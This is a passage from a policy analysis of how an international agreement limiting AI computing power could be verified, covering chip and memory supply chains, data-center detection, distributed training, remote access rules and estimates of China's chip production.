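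Southeast Asian governments already struggle to prevent the illegal diversion of restricted chips, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, so an inspectorate couldn't rely on local customs officers alone. It would also have to negotiate with each government separately. In Europe, the nuclear agency Euratom has its own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA, but the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is unlikely to create an equivalent for chips. The bloc emphasizes sovereignty and non-interference, and the framework it launched in 2025 for an integrated chip supply chain depends on what each member chooses to do, according to Beltran's *Can Southeast Asia pitch itself as an ‘all-in-one’ chip hub?* (2026).

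India may be the hardest of the four to bring in. It never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty allows only five states to keep nuclear weapons. A compute agreement that let the United States and China keep large stocks of AI chips while limiting everyone else would invite the same objection. India does accept IAEA inspections at a list of civilian nuclear facilities under a separate agreement, and a similar arrangement could work for packaging plants.

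The most workable arrangement is probably for parent firms to report output, stocks and shipments for all their plants, and for host states to let inspectors check those reports. Inspectors could visit ordinary plants rarely as long as HBM makers' records showed that no stacks had gone there. They would have to visit more often if designers adopted SPHBM4, because ordinary plants could package it. In either case, these visits would be the only check on chips that use GDDR or LPDDR.

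### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Some of these governments already cooperate on AI supply chains through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that began in December 2025. Singapore was one of the seven countries that signed its original declaration, and by August 2026 there were 25 signatories (Kertai, 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*).

On November 15, ten countries signed another document, the San Francisco Declaration. They included India and Singapore but not Malaysia or Vietnam. The others were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

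The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies, including manufacturing capabilities, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks. They promised to cooperate in protecting both, called for stronger enforcement of national policies, and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains. The declaration creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like legal obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). None of its reported commitments involves inspecting plants, counting chips or limiting computing power.

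CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticized Pax Silica for vague commitments and unclear membership criteria. The working groups could make the commitments more specific, for example by agreeing on a common format for recording shipments of HBM and AI chips. Inspectors could later use these records, but the declaration doesn't require anyone to keep them.

Parts of the declaration could make a compute agreement harder to reach. Its signatories want to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence or control", and CEPA reads the wider initiative as a response to China. A government that had just signed the declaration might find it awkward to let Chinese inspectors into Micron's plant. The agreement would have to limit inspectors' access tightly, for instance to counting stacks and packages at the gate.

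Malaysia's absence doesn't mean it would refuse inspections. The government is determined to stay neutral between the United States and China, according to The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026). It has commercial reasons to do so, since Southeast Asia exported $42.2 billion of semiconductors and components to China in 2023 and $15.1 billion to the United States, by Beltran's figures. In early December, Malaysia's prime minister told two ministers to assess how US chip export restrictions would affect the country's industry, according to CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Malaysia might well find an international inspectorate that includes both powers easier to accept than a group led by one of them.

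## Data centers

Inspectors at a factory or packaging plant can count only the chips made after an agreement begins. By the end of March 2026, the world already had 20.2 million H100-equivalents, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis. Inspectors would have to find those chips mostly in data centers. Data centers are also the only place to check what chips are computing.

Data centers do badly on the other tests, though. There are thousands of them, and small ones are easy to hide. New ones are also quick to build. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A state that already has the chips needs only a building with power and cooling.

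### Who has the existing chips

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who owns AI chips. It starts with the makers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. From these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

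Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is still 18 times the significant quantity of 55,000 in the earlier example of a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

Inspectors can't locate a chip just by knowing who bought it. Companies often build data centers abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership figures don't cover location. Inspectors could demand sales records from Nvidia and other chipmakers, but the first buyer may be a server assembler that has since resold the chips.

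Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the stock to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Even the low end is more than five significant quantities. China's opening declaration would have to include these chips, but their owners would have good reason not to report them.

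### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI also keeps a catalog of AI data centers, which shows how much a small group can find without inspection rights. In November 2025, it covered 13 large US sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Coverage reached 26 percent in March 2026. By December 3, it was 46 percent, although Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 percent is therefore well out of date.

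The catalog now lists 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI gives these figures for the five with the most computing power:

| Site | Owner of the hardware | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
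| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These five hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents, so permanent teams at a few dozen sites could cover a large share of the stock. Epoch AI mostly looks for large, recent sites and says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount, so the other half of the world's AI computing power isn't necessarily hidden.

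Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or databases, then confirm it with satellite images and permits. They can distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. The method works in China too. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

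The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the chips use. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. From the power available for computing, it can then estimate the number of chips:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{power for computing equipment}}{\text{rated power per chip} \times 1.74}$$

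Multiplying a chip's rated power by 1.74 allows for the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. A site with 100 megawatts for computing can therefore power about 48,000 chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts each.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true number in this example could easily be between 34,000 and 67,000. At a site as large as Colossus 2, an error of that size would exceed 400,000 H100-equivalents, or more than seven significant quantities. Inspectors can use satellite images to find a site, but they have to go inside to count the chips.

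### How small a site satellites can find

The main evidence on smaller sites is Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that detects data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s because 10 megawatts is enough to power that many. They acknowledge that the figure rests on this one open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Four sites are also a very small sample, since a program that found half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. Clymer's sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range.

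If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a country with 5 million commercial buildings would produce 5,000 false alarms. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as electricity records, to narrow these down.

Detection should get harder as sites shrink, for good physical reasons. The table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which takes its global counts from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

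| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between the counts above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Its cooling towers would be unusual for a building that size. About 43 percent of US commercial buildings larger than roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones.

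A data center with 1,000 H100s is small enough to do without cooling towers. Its chillers are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data center with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with the kind of air conditioning that 43 percent of US commercial buildings have. Drones could take sharper pictures, but they would show the same ordinary equipment.

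Electricity records also become less useful for finding AI clusters as the clusters get smaller. AI chips can draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but a constant load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A load of 1 megawatt could also come from a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. At 100 kilowatts, a cluster is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

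Pilz and Heim give their counts with a 70 percent confidence interval. The counts are probably too low, because they miss many company-owned and Chinese data centers. They also cover data centers of every kind. In 2024, non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data center power, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart.

These signs all depend on power, not the number of chips, so the limit in H100-equivalents rises as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite growth in performance per watt by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Working sites have improved less so far. Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, only slightly more than the 1,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten assume for H100s.

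### Deliberate concealment

Clymer's test and Epoch AI's catalog mostly concern sites that nobody was trying to hide. A state that wanted to hide a site could start with an existing data center, where chillers and generators would surprise nobody. It could also build underground, or generate its own power so that no utility had a record. Scher and Thiergart point out that there are at least 100 US naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

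Some commercial designs are already hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power, but a state could keep using it by spacing its chips out in a larger building.

Other detection methods work best when inspectors already suspect a particular place. Sensors near a building can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, though the operator can dampen these vibrations. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to help with a single site, because most communication in a training run stays inside the building. Whistleblowers may be the most useful source, but small sites employ few people who could report them.

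Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The significant quantity of 55,000 is in the middle of that range, so one hidden site could be enough to violate even a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

### Chips or data centers

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should mainly track chips rather than look for data centers. Nearly every AI chip comes from a few factories, whereas most data centers have nothing to do with AI. Some data centers run classified government networks, and no state would want foreign inspectors to visit those sites. They also doubt that inspectors could find the data centers that matter.

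In distributed training, several sites train one model together. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 US homes. Together, at 50 percent utilization, the sites could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 117 days, or about five months if splitting the run made it 30 percent slower. Each site would be below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked reliably.

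Distance makes training harder because the sites must keep their copies of the model in agreement. In ordinary training, each site processes different data, calculates adjustments to the model and shares them with the others after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, one set of adjustments is 1.6 trillion bits. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site must send about 160 gigabits per second.

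DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces this by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. With an exchange every 100 steps, the average in this example falls to 1.6 gigabits per second. Compressing each adjustment to 4 bits lowers it to 0.4 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business connection can carry.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, when the evidence for such methods came mostly from small models. Results since then have strengthened their case. In 2025, Google researchers tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that its performance remained predictable as models grew. In March 2026, the Templar project released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training operations is six times the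 number of parameters times the number of tokens:

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

That is about half the threshold for a ban set at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Distributed training would be a practical way to evade a ban set that low.

A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations is about 2,000 times larger than Covenant-72B's, so the evidence that a run of that size could be split between sites is less direct. But the leading companies already split large runs between sites with fast connections. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centers, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. A state could lay fiber between its own secret sites, and 11 sites of 5,000 H100s would be enough for a significant quantity. An agreement should assume that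 splitting a run between such sites would work.

An obvious objection to Scher and Thiergart is that tracking chips from the factory does not cover the more than 20 million H100-equivalents that have already left it. If production stopped completely, those older chips would be the only ones left to monitor.

Scher and Thiergart partly accept this. Their plan starts with states declaring their data centers and inspectors visiting them, and they recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. They also think that searching for data centers may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter, though distributed training means smaller ones probably matter too. The disagreement is mainly about how to find undeclared chips. For older chips, following sales records from maker to owner to building looks more promising than searching satellite images, because the records cover small sites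 as well as large ones. Satellite images are still useful for checking whether a declaration has left out a large site.

### Counting chips on site

Scher and Thiergart consider on-site counting feasible with current technology. Much as in Baker's sketch, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against a registry of each chip's owner and location. If they worried that chips could disappear between visits, they could install cameras and guard the exits.

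Large sites are fairly easy to count. A common Nvidia rack holds 72 B200 chips, so 55,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 330 racks. If Colossus 2 had only racks of this type, it would have about 8,900. Inspectors would need to examine only about 60 chips there to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 55,000 H100-equivalents were missing, according to the formula used earlier for random checks.

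The declaration has to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 processors, and Epoch AI finds that people in the industry often say "GB200" when they mean a single B200. A state that declared 50,000 GB200s could therefore have either 50,000 or 100,000 B200s.

Small sites would take much more of the inspectors' time. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings, for example by offering tax incentives to universities and startups that keep their chips in large data centers. The owners could still use the chips remotely. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be much harder to agree on.

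Some chips can report roughly where they are. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 1 millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. In November 2026, Nvidia was introducing location checks for some cloud companies outside the United States, using a tool that covers 100,000 processors, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

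A location check is only as secure as the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a capable state with physical access to the chip. They estimate that chips with strong enough protection are at least two years away, and that a tamper-proof enclosure for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another to produce and install. Inspectors would need to find the existing chips before the enclosures could be fitted.

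Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips do, for example by accounting for every chip-hour. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing for 95 percent of that time, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That would exceed a ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations but be negligible compared with a threshold of 10<sup>27</sup>.

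To confirm the declared work, inspectors could repeat part of it on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think building such computers could take years, and they see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other, but a link to everything else that is fast enough only for text, not for the updates from a training run. This would also hinder distributed training, but the limit would have to be very low because DiLoCo and compression reduce the data that sites must exchange.

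### The US rule on remote access

Controlling where chips go doesn't control who uses them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) addressed this with a rule, effective November 19, 2026, to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement also covers subsidiaries of those companies, and later changes in how a data center uses its chips.

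The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, which gives the same result.

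A cluster of that size uses less than 1 megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The rule therefore depends on what cloud companies and their suppliers know about customers. At 50 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 42 years to perform 10<sup>27</sup>.

The rule counts linked data centers together if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's work between its own sites. An agreement could use a similar definition to address distributed training. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of 80 unrelated providers and connect them itself, and no provider would know the total. The agreement would need a central register of large customers to detect this.

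The rule's list of countries shows how widely AI chips have already spread. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies. Trade data for 2024 and 2025 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show $3.8 billion of servers arriving in China from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that the US government also suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

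Chinese companies may get even more computing power by renting it than through smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.7 million or 2.8 million, and the 2.7 million estimate includes an allowance for Western cloud services.

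An agreement that limited each country's computing power would have to specify whether a rented chip in Johor, Malaysia, counts toward the limit for Malaysia, the owner's country or the customer's country. Inspectors at the data center could count the chip under any of these rules, but they would need the provider's customer records to apply a limit based on the customer's country.

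## China's domestic chip production under a US–China agreement

Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle foreign AI chips, but China also makes its own. It is the only US rival with companies at every stage of the supply chain. An agreement between the two countries would have to cover those companies. Outsiders know little about how much they produce.

### The chain in late 2026

SMIC makes most of the logic dies. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), SMIC used two processes for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, one in the 7-nanometer class and one at about 6 nanometers. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to use repeated DUV exposures instead.

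Huawei has also built its own supply chain. Through acquisitions and startups, it controls companies that make materials, equipment, memory and logic chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Memory is the weakest stage. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. But no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume yet, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei nevertheless ships its own HBM, from an unnamed supplier.

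| Stage | Company | Main location | Work relevant to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC | Shanghai | Dies in the 7 nm class |
| Logic | Huali | Shanghai | Reportedly preparing a 7 nm line |
| Logic | PXW, linked to Huawei | Shenzhen | Advanced logic |
| Memory | CXMT | Hefei and Beijing | DRAM, developing HBM |
| Memory | SwaySure, linked to Huawei | Shenzhen | DRAM |
| Memory | XMC, an affiliate of the flash memory maker YMTC | Wuhan | Developing HBM |
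| Packaging | SJ Semiconductor and JCET | Jiangyin | Advanced packaging |
| Packaging | Tongfu | Nantong | Ordinary and advanced packaging |

China is strong in ordinary chip packaging, and JCET and Tongfu are among the world's largest contract packagers. Much less is publicly known about how many AI chips their plants could package.

Huawei and Cambricon are the leading chip designers and are likely to dominate China's market for AI server chips, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). Fifteen companies are competing for SMIC's most advanced lines. Huawei has 43 percent of that capacity in 2026 and Cambricon has 11 percent, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, so less than half is left for the other companies.

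### How many AI chips China makes

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the main production estimates for 2025 and adds two scenarios for later years. The table converts them to H100-equivalents using the chips' rated speeds. On this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100 and its newer Ascend 950 about 0.5.

| Source | Year | Finished chips | H100-equivalents |
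|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | 230,000–300,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | 150,000–230,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | 630,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2 million | 1.0 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 2.0 million |

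Rated speed flatters the 910C. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that it performs 60 percent as well as an H100.

The estimates differ partly because the Commerce Department's figure covers all of China, whereas the other two for 2025 cover only Huawei. Yield is another reason. An Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and a wafer has room for about 80 such dies. At that size, 10,000 wafers are enough for 80,000 chips if 20 percent of the dies work, and for 160,000 if 40 percent do. An estimate of chip output based on an exact count of the wafers SMIC had started could therefore still be wrong by a factor of two.

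In 2023 and 2024, Taiwan's TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies that reached Huawei despite export controls. McGuire thinks most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips may contain TSMC dies. If so, some of China's apparent chip production in 2025 was the packaging of dies TSMC had made earlier.

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers from TSMC, which they called a relatively low volume compared with SMIC's output. Three million dies would take about 37,000 wafers even if every die worked. These analysts follow the industry full time, yet they seem to have greatly underestimated one of the most important numbers.

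For an inspectorate, the remaining uncertainty is large. The lowest and highest estimates for 2025 are 200,000 chips apart, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly three times the significant quantity of 55,000 in the earlier example of a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. For 2026, McGuire's two scenarios are more than 11 significant quantities apart. He made the high case generous to Huawei to show that export controls work even then, so it isn't a forecast, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

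### Memory is probably the limit

SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 Ascend 910Cs, but expected a shortage of HBM to limit it to 200,000–300,000 finished chips. Each 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so finishing the other 450,000–550,000 chips would have required another 3.6 to 4.4 million stacks. Based on the earlier estimate of world production, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron together now make that many in less than two weeks.

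The shortage has continued in 2026. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an accelerator card with its Ascend 950DT chip, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, also raised their prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, links the increases to the sharply rising cost of HBM.

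Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, emphasize the shortage of wafers instead. They call it a more immediate constraint than design skill, but not than memory, so both accounts can be true. A small designer may be unable to get wafers, while Huawei has dies waiting for memory. For the country as a whole, memory looks like the tighter limit, though strong demand alone could push prices up.

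If the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits chip production, unused dies accumulate. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, 0.9 to 1.1 million dies from 2025 would have gone into storage unless Huawei used them in other products. With enough HBM, they could become roughly 340,000 to 420,000 H100-equivalents, or six to eight significant quantities, without SMIC starting another wafer. An agreement that monitored only new wafers would miss these dies.

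### A bridge between two SMIC buildings

Two of SMIC's fabs are connected by a wafer bridge, an overhead track that automatically carries wafers between them so that they work as a single fab. In October 2024, US rules treated them as separate. One was on the US trade blacklist and worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The other could import many kinds of advanced equipment because it officially ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues found it hard to believe that the two fabs shared nothing over the bridge.

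An inspectorate that drew its boundary around one building would have the same problem. Suppose 10,000 wafers enter building A in a month, 8,000 leave through the gate, and 2,000 cross the bridge to building B, supposedly for work on an older process. The inspectors at A have no right to follow those 2,000, so they lose track of a fifth of the wafers. If the boundary encloses both buildings, wafers crossing the bridge stay inside it, and inspectors need to count only what passes through the outer gates.

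The capacity of building A also depends on the machines in building B. If each building has five immersion machines, and each machine can support 2,900 finished wafers a month, A's limit is 29,000 wafers a month. An inspector who saw only A's machines would estimate 14,500.

Extending the blacklist to every building connected by a bridge wouldn't be enough, because companies can truck goods between nearby sites, or have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them later. Pengjin, a Huawei-linked startup that wasn't on the blacklist, was building a cleanroom across the street from the blacklisted company PXW. In Shenzhen, the new Pensun fab stood next to an SMIC site. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend treating all fabs in China as interchangeable.

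That makes sense for export controls but not for a treaty, since inspectors can't treat a whole country as one site. A workable definition would probably count buildings as one site if they share wafers, machines, staff or production software, or if they have the same owner and stand within, say, a kilometer of each other. An owner who wanted to exclude a building would have to let inspectors look inside first. The IAEA's Additional Protocol covers the other buildings on nuclear sites for a similar reason.

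Technical thresholds can also miss production they were meant to cover. The 2022 US rules covered CXMT's advanced DRAM because of the size of its smallest features. In 2023, the US government changed how it measured those features, and the same CXMT process fell just outside the rules. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nanometers to 19. A definition based on what a production line makes, such as dies with the vertical connections that HBM needs, would be harder to get around.

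### The Chinese stages and the four tests

| Stage | Number of sites | Ease of hiding one | How quickly output could grow | What a count shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Few companies, uncertain number of buildings | Hard to hide a large fab, easy to mislabel one | Quickly, by moving lines from phone chips | Dies, many of them still without memory |
| HBM | Uncertain | Easy for a small stacking line | Depends mainly on CXMT | The best current upper limit on output |
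| Packaging | A few known plants, many that could convert | Easy | Within a year or two | Finished chips, by model |

Logic fabs do worse on the test of growth in China than elsewhere. ASML can't hold back machines that Chinese fabs already have, and China has started making its own immersion lithography machines. A US rule of November 2026 also tightened Chinese designers' access to foreign fabs, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. The rule will probably push more of their orders to SMIC, and outsiders would then learn less about Chinese chips from TSMC's records.

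High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best thing to count in China as long as it stays scarce, but inspectors would first have to find out who makes the HBM that Huawei uses. It could come from an undeclared Chinese production line, which inspectors would have to find, or from foreign stock that Huawei bought before the export controls of December 2024, which will run out. The shortage may last only a few years, because CXMT has many ordinary DRAM lines that it could convert to HBM.

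In China, as elsewhere, packaging plants would give the most accurate count of new chips. But China has many other packagers with experienced staff who could take over the work, so a hidden plant would be easier to set up there than almost anywhere else. Monitors would therefore need to back up the packaging count by also counting HBM and dies.

### What outsiders could check without access

Satellite images are good for finding fabs. Patel and colleagues used them to locate the Pengjin and Pensun buildings, and an intelligence agency could also use them to follow construction and estimate power use from cooling equipment. Sales records show how much foreign equipment a company has bought, but not where it ends up.

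Finished chips reveal more. Anyone who buys an Ascend card can open it, identify the process used for the logic die and often tell who made the memory. Serial numbers might even give a production total. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If a factory numbers its products in sequence from 1, and *m* is the highest number in a random sample of *k*, the estimate is:

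$$N \approx m\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) - 1$$

If a buyer sampled 25 chips and the highest serial number was 380,000, the estimate would be about 395,000 chips, with a typical error of about 16,000. That error is well under one significant quantity, and the estimate would be much better than the public ones for 2025. However, Huawei could defeat the method by numbering its chips at random, and a buyer would struggle to get a random sample.

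Outsiders can't see SMIC's yield, how many dies and HBM stacks are in storage, or which wafers cross the bridge, and most of the disagreement over China's output comes from these unknowns. Intelligence agencies may have sources inside the companies, which would help a great deal.

### From declaration to challenge inspection

An agreement would plausibly start with a baseline declaration, in which each state listed its AI chips, loose logic dies, HBM stacks, production sites and lithography machines. For China's dies, inspectors would check the following balance:

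$$\text{dies in storage} = \text{dies from TSMC} + \text{good dies from Chinese fabs} - \text{dies packaged} - \text{dies destroyed}$$

Foreign records can confirm some of these terms. TSMC knows how many Ascend dies it shipped, and Samsung and SK hynix know how much HBM they sold to Chinese buyers before the controls. The number of good dies from Chinese fabs is harder to confirm. If SMIC made 1.5 million good dies in a year and inspectors were unsure of the yield by a fifth either way, they could miss 300,000 dies. That would be enough for 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about two significant quantities, so the baseline would have to include SMIC's own production logs.

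To get smuggled chips declared too, the United States could promise not to punish anyone for chips reported by a fixed date. American prosecutors would strongly object, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

Production monitoring would come next, and any delay would let more chips go unmonitored. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes a significant quantity about every 32 days in 2026, and in his high case, about every 16 days. Inspectors could begin at the gates of the declared packaging plants and HBM-stacking lines, where they would learn little about how SMIC makes its dies. They could later extend monitoring to the fabs, with a single boundary around each cluster of buildings.

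Challenge inspections would cover undeclared sites. Either side could request short-notice visits to a neighboring building, a warehouse or an ordinary DRAM fab, up to a yearly limit. This right may be of limited use. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have had a similar one since 1997, and none of them used it in the treaty's first quarter-century, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. A yearly quota of routine short-notice visits that inspectors had to use up would avoid that stigma.

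China would have a particular objection to declaring its chip production sites, machines and suppliers. The United States has blacklisted many of the companies involved and could use the information to plan its next round of sanctions. Restricting the data to the inspectorate would help, but American officials who had seen it would still know what it contained. A US promise not to sanction any site for activities it had declared would be a stronger protection.

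If the two sides couldn't agree on access to fabs, they might settle for a narrower treaty. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground. Underground tests were the ones that required intrusive verification, according to War on the Rocks. The equivalent for computing power would be a limit on large data centers, which are visible from outside. It would not cover Chinese or American chip production, so both countries could keep building up the stock of chips they would need to break out of the agreement.

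### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings produced the AI safety channel and the pledge on military decisions, as well as new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce until January 10, 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

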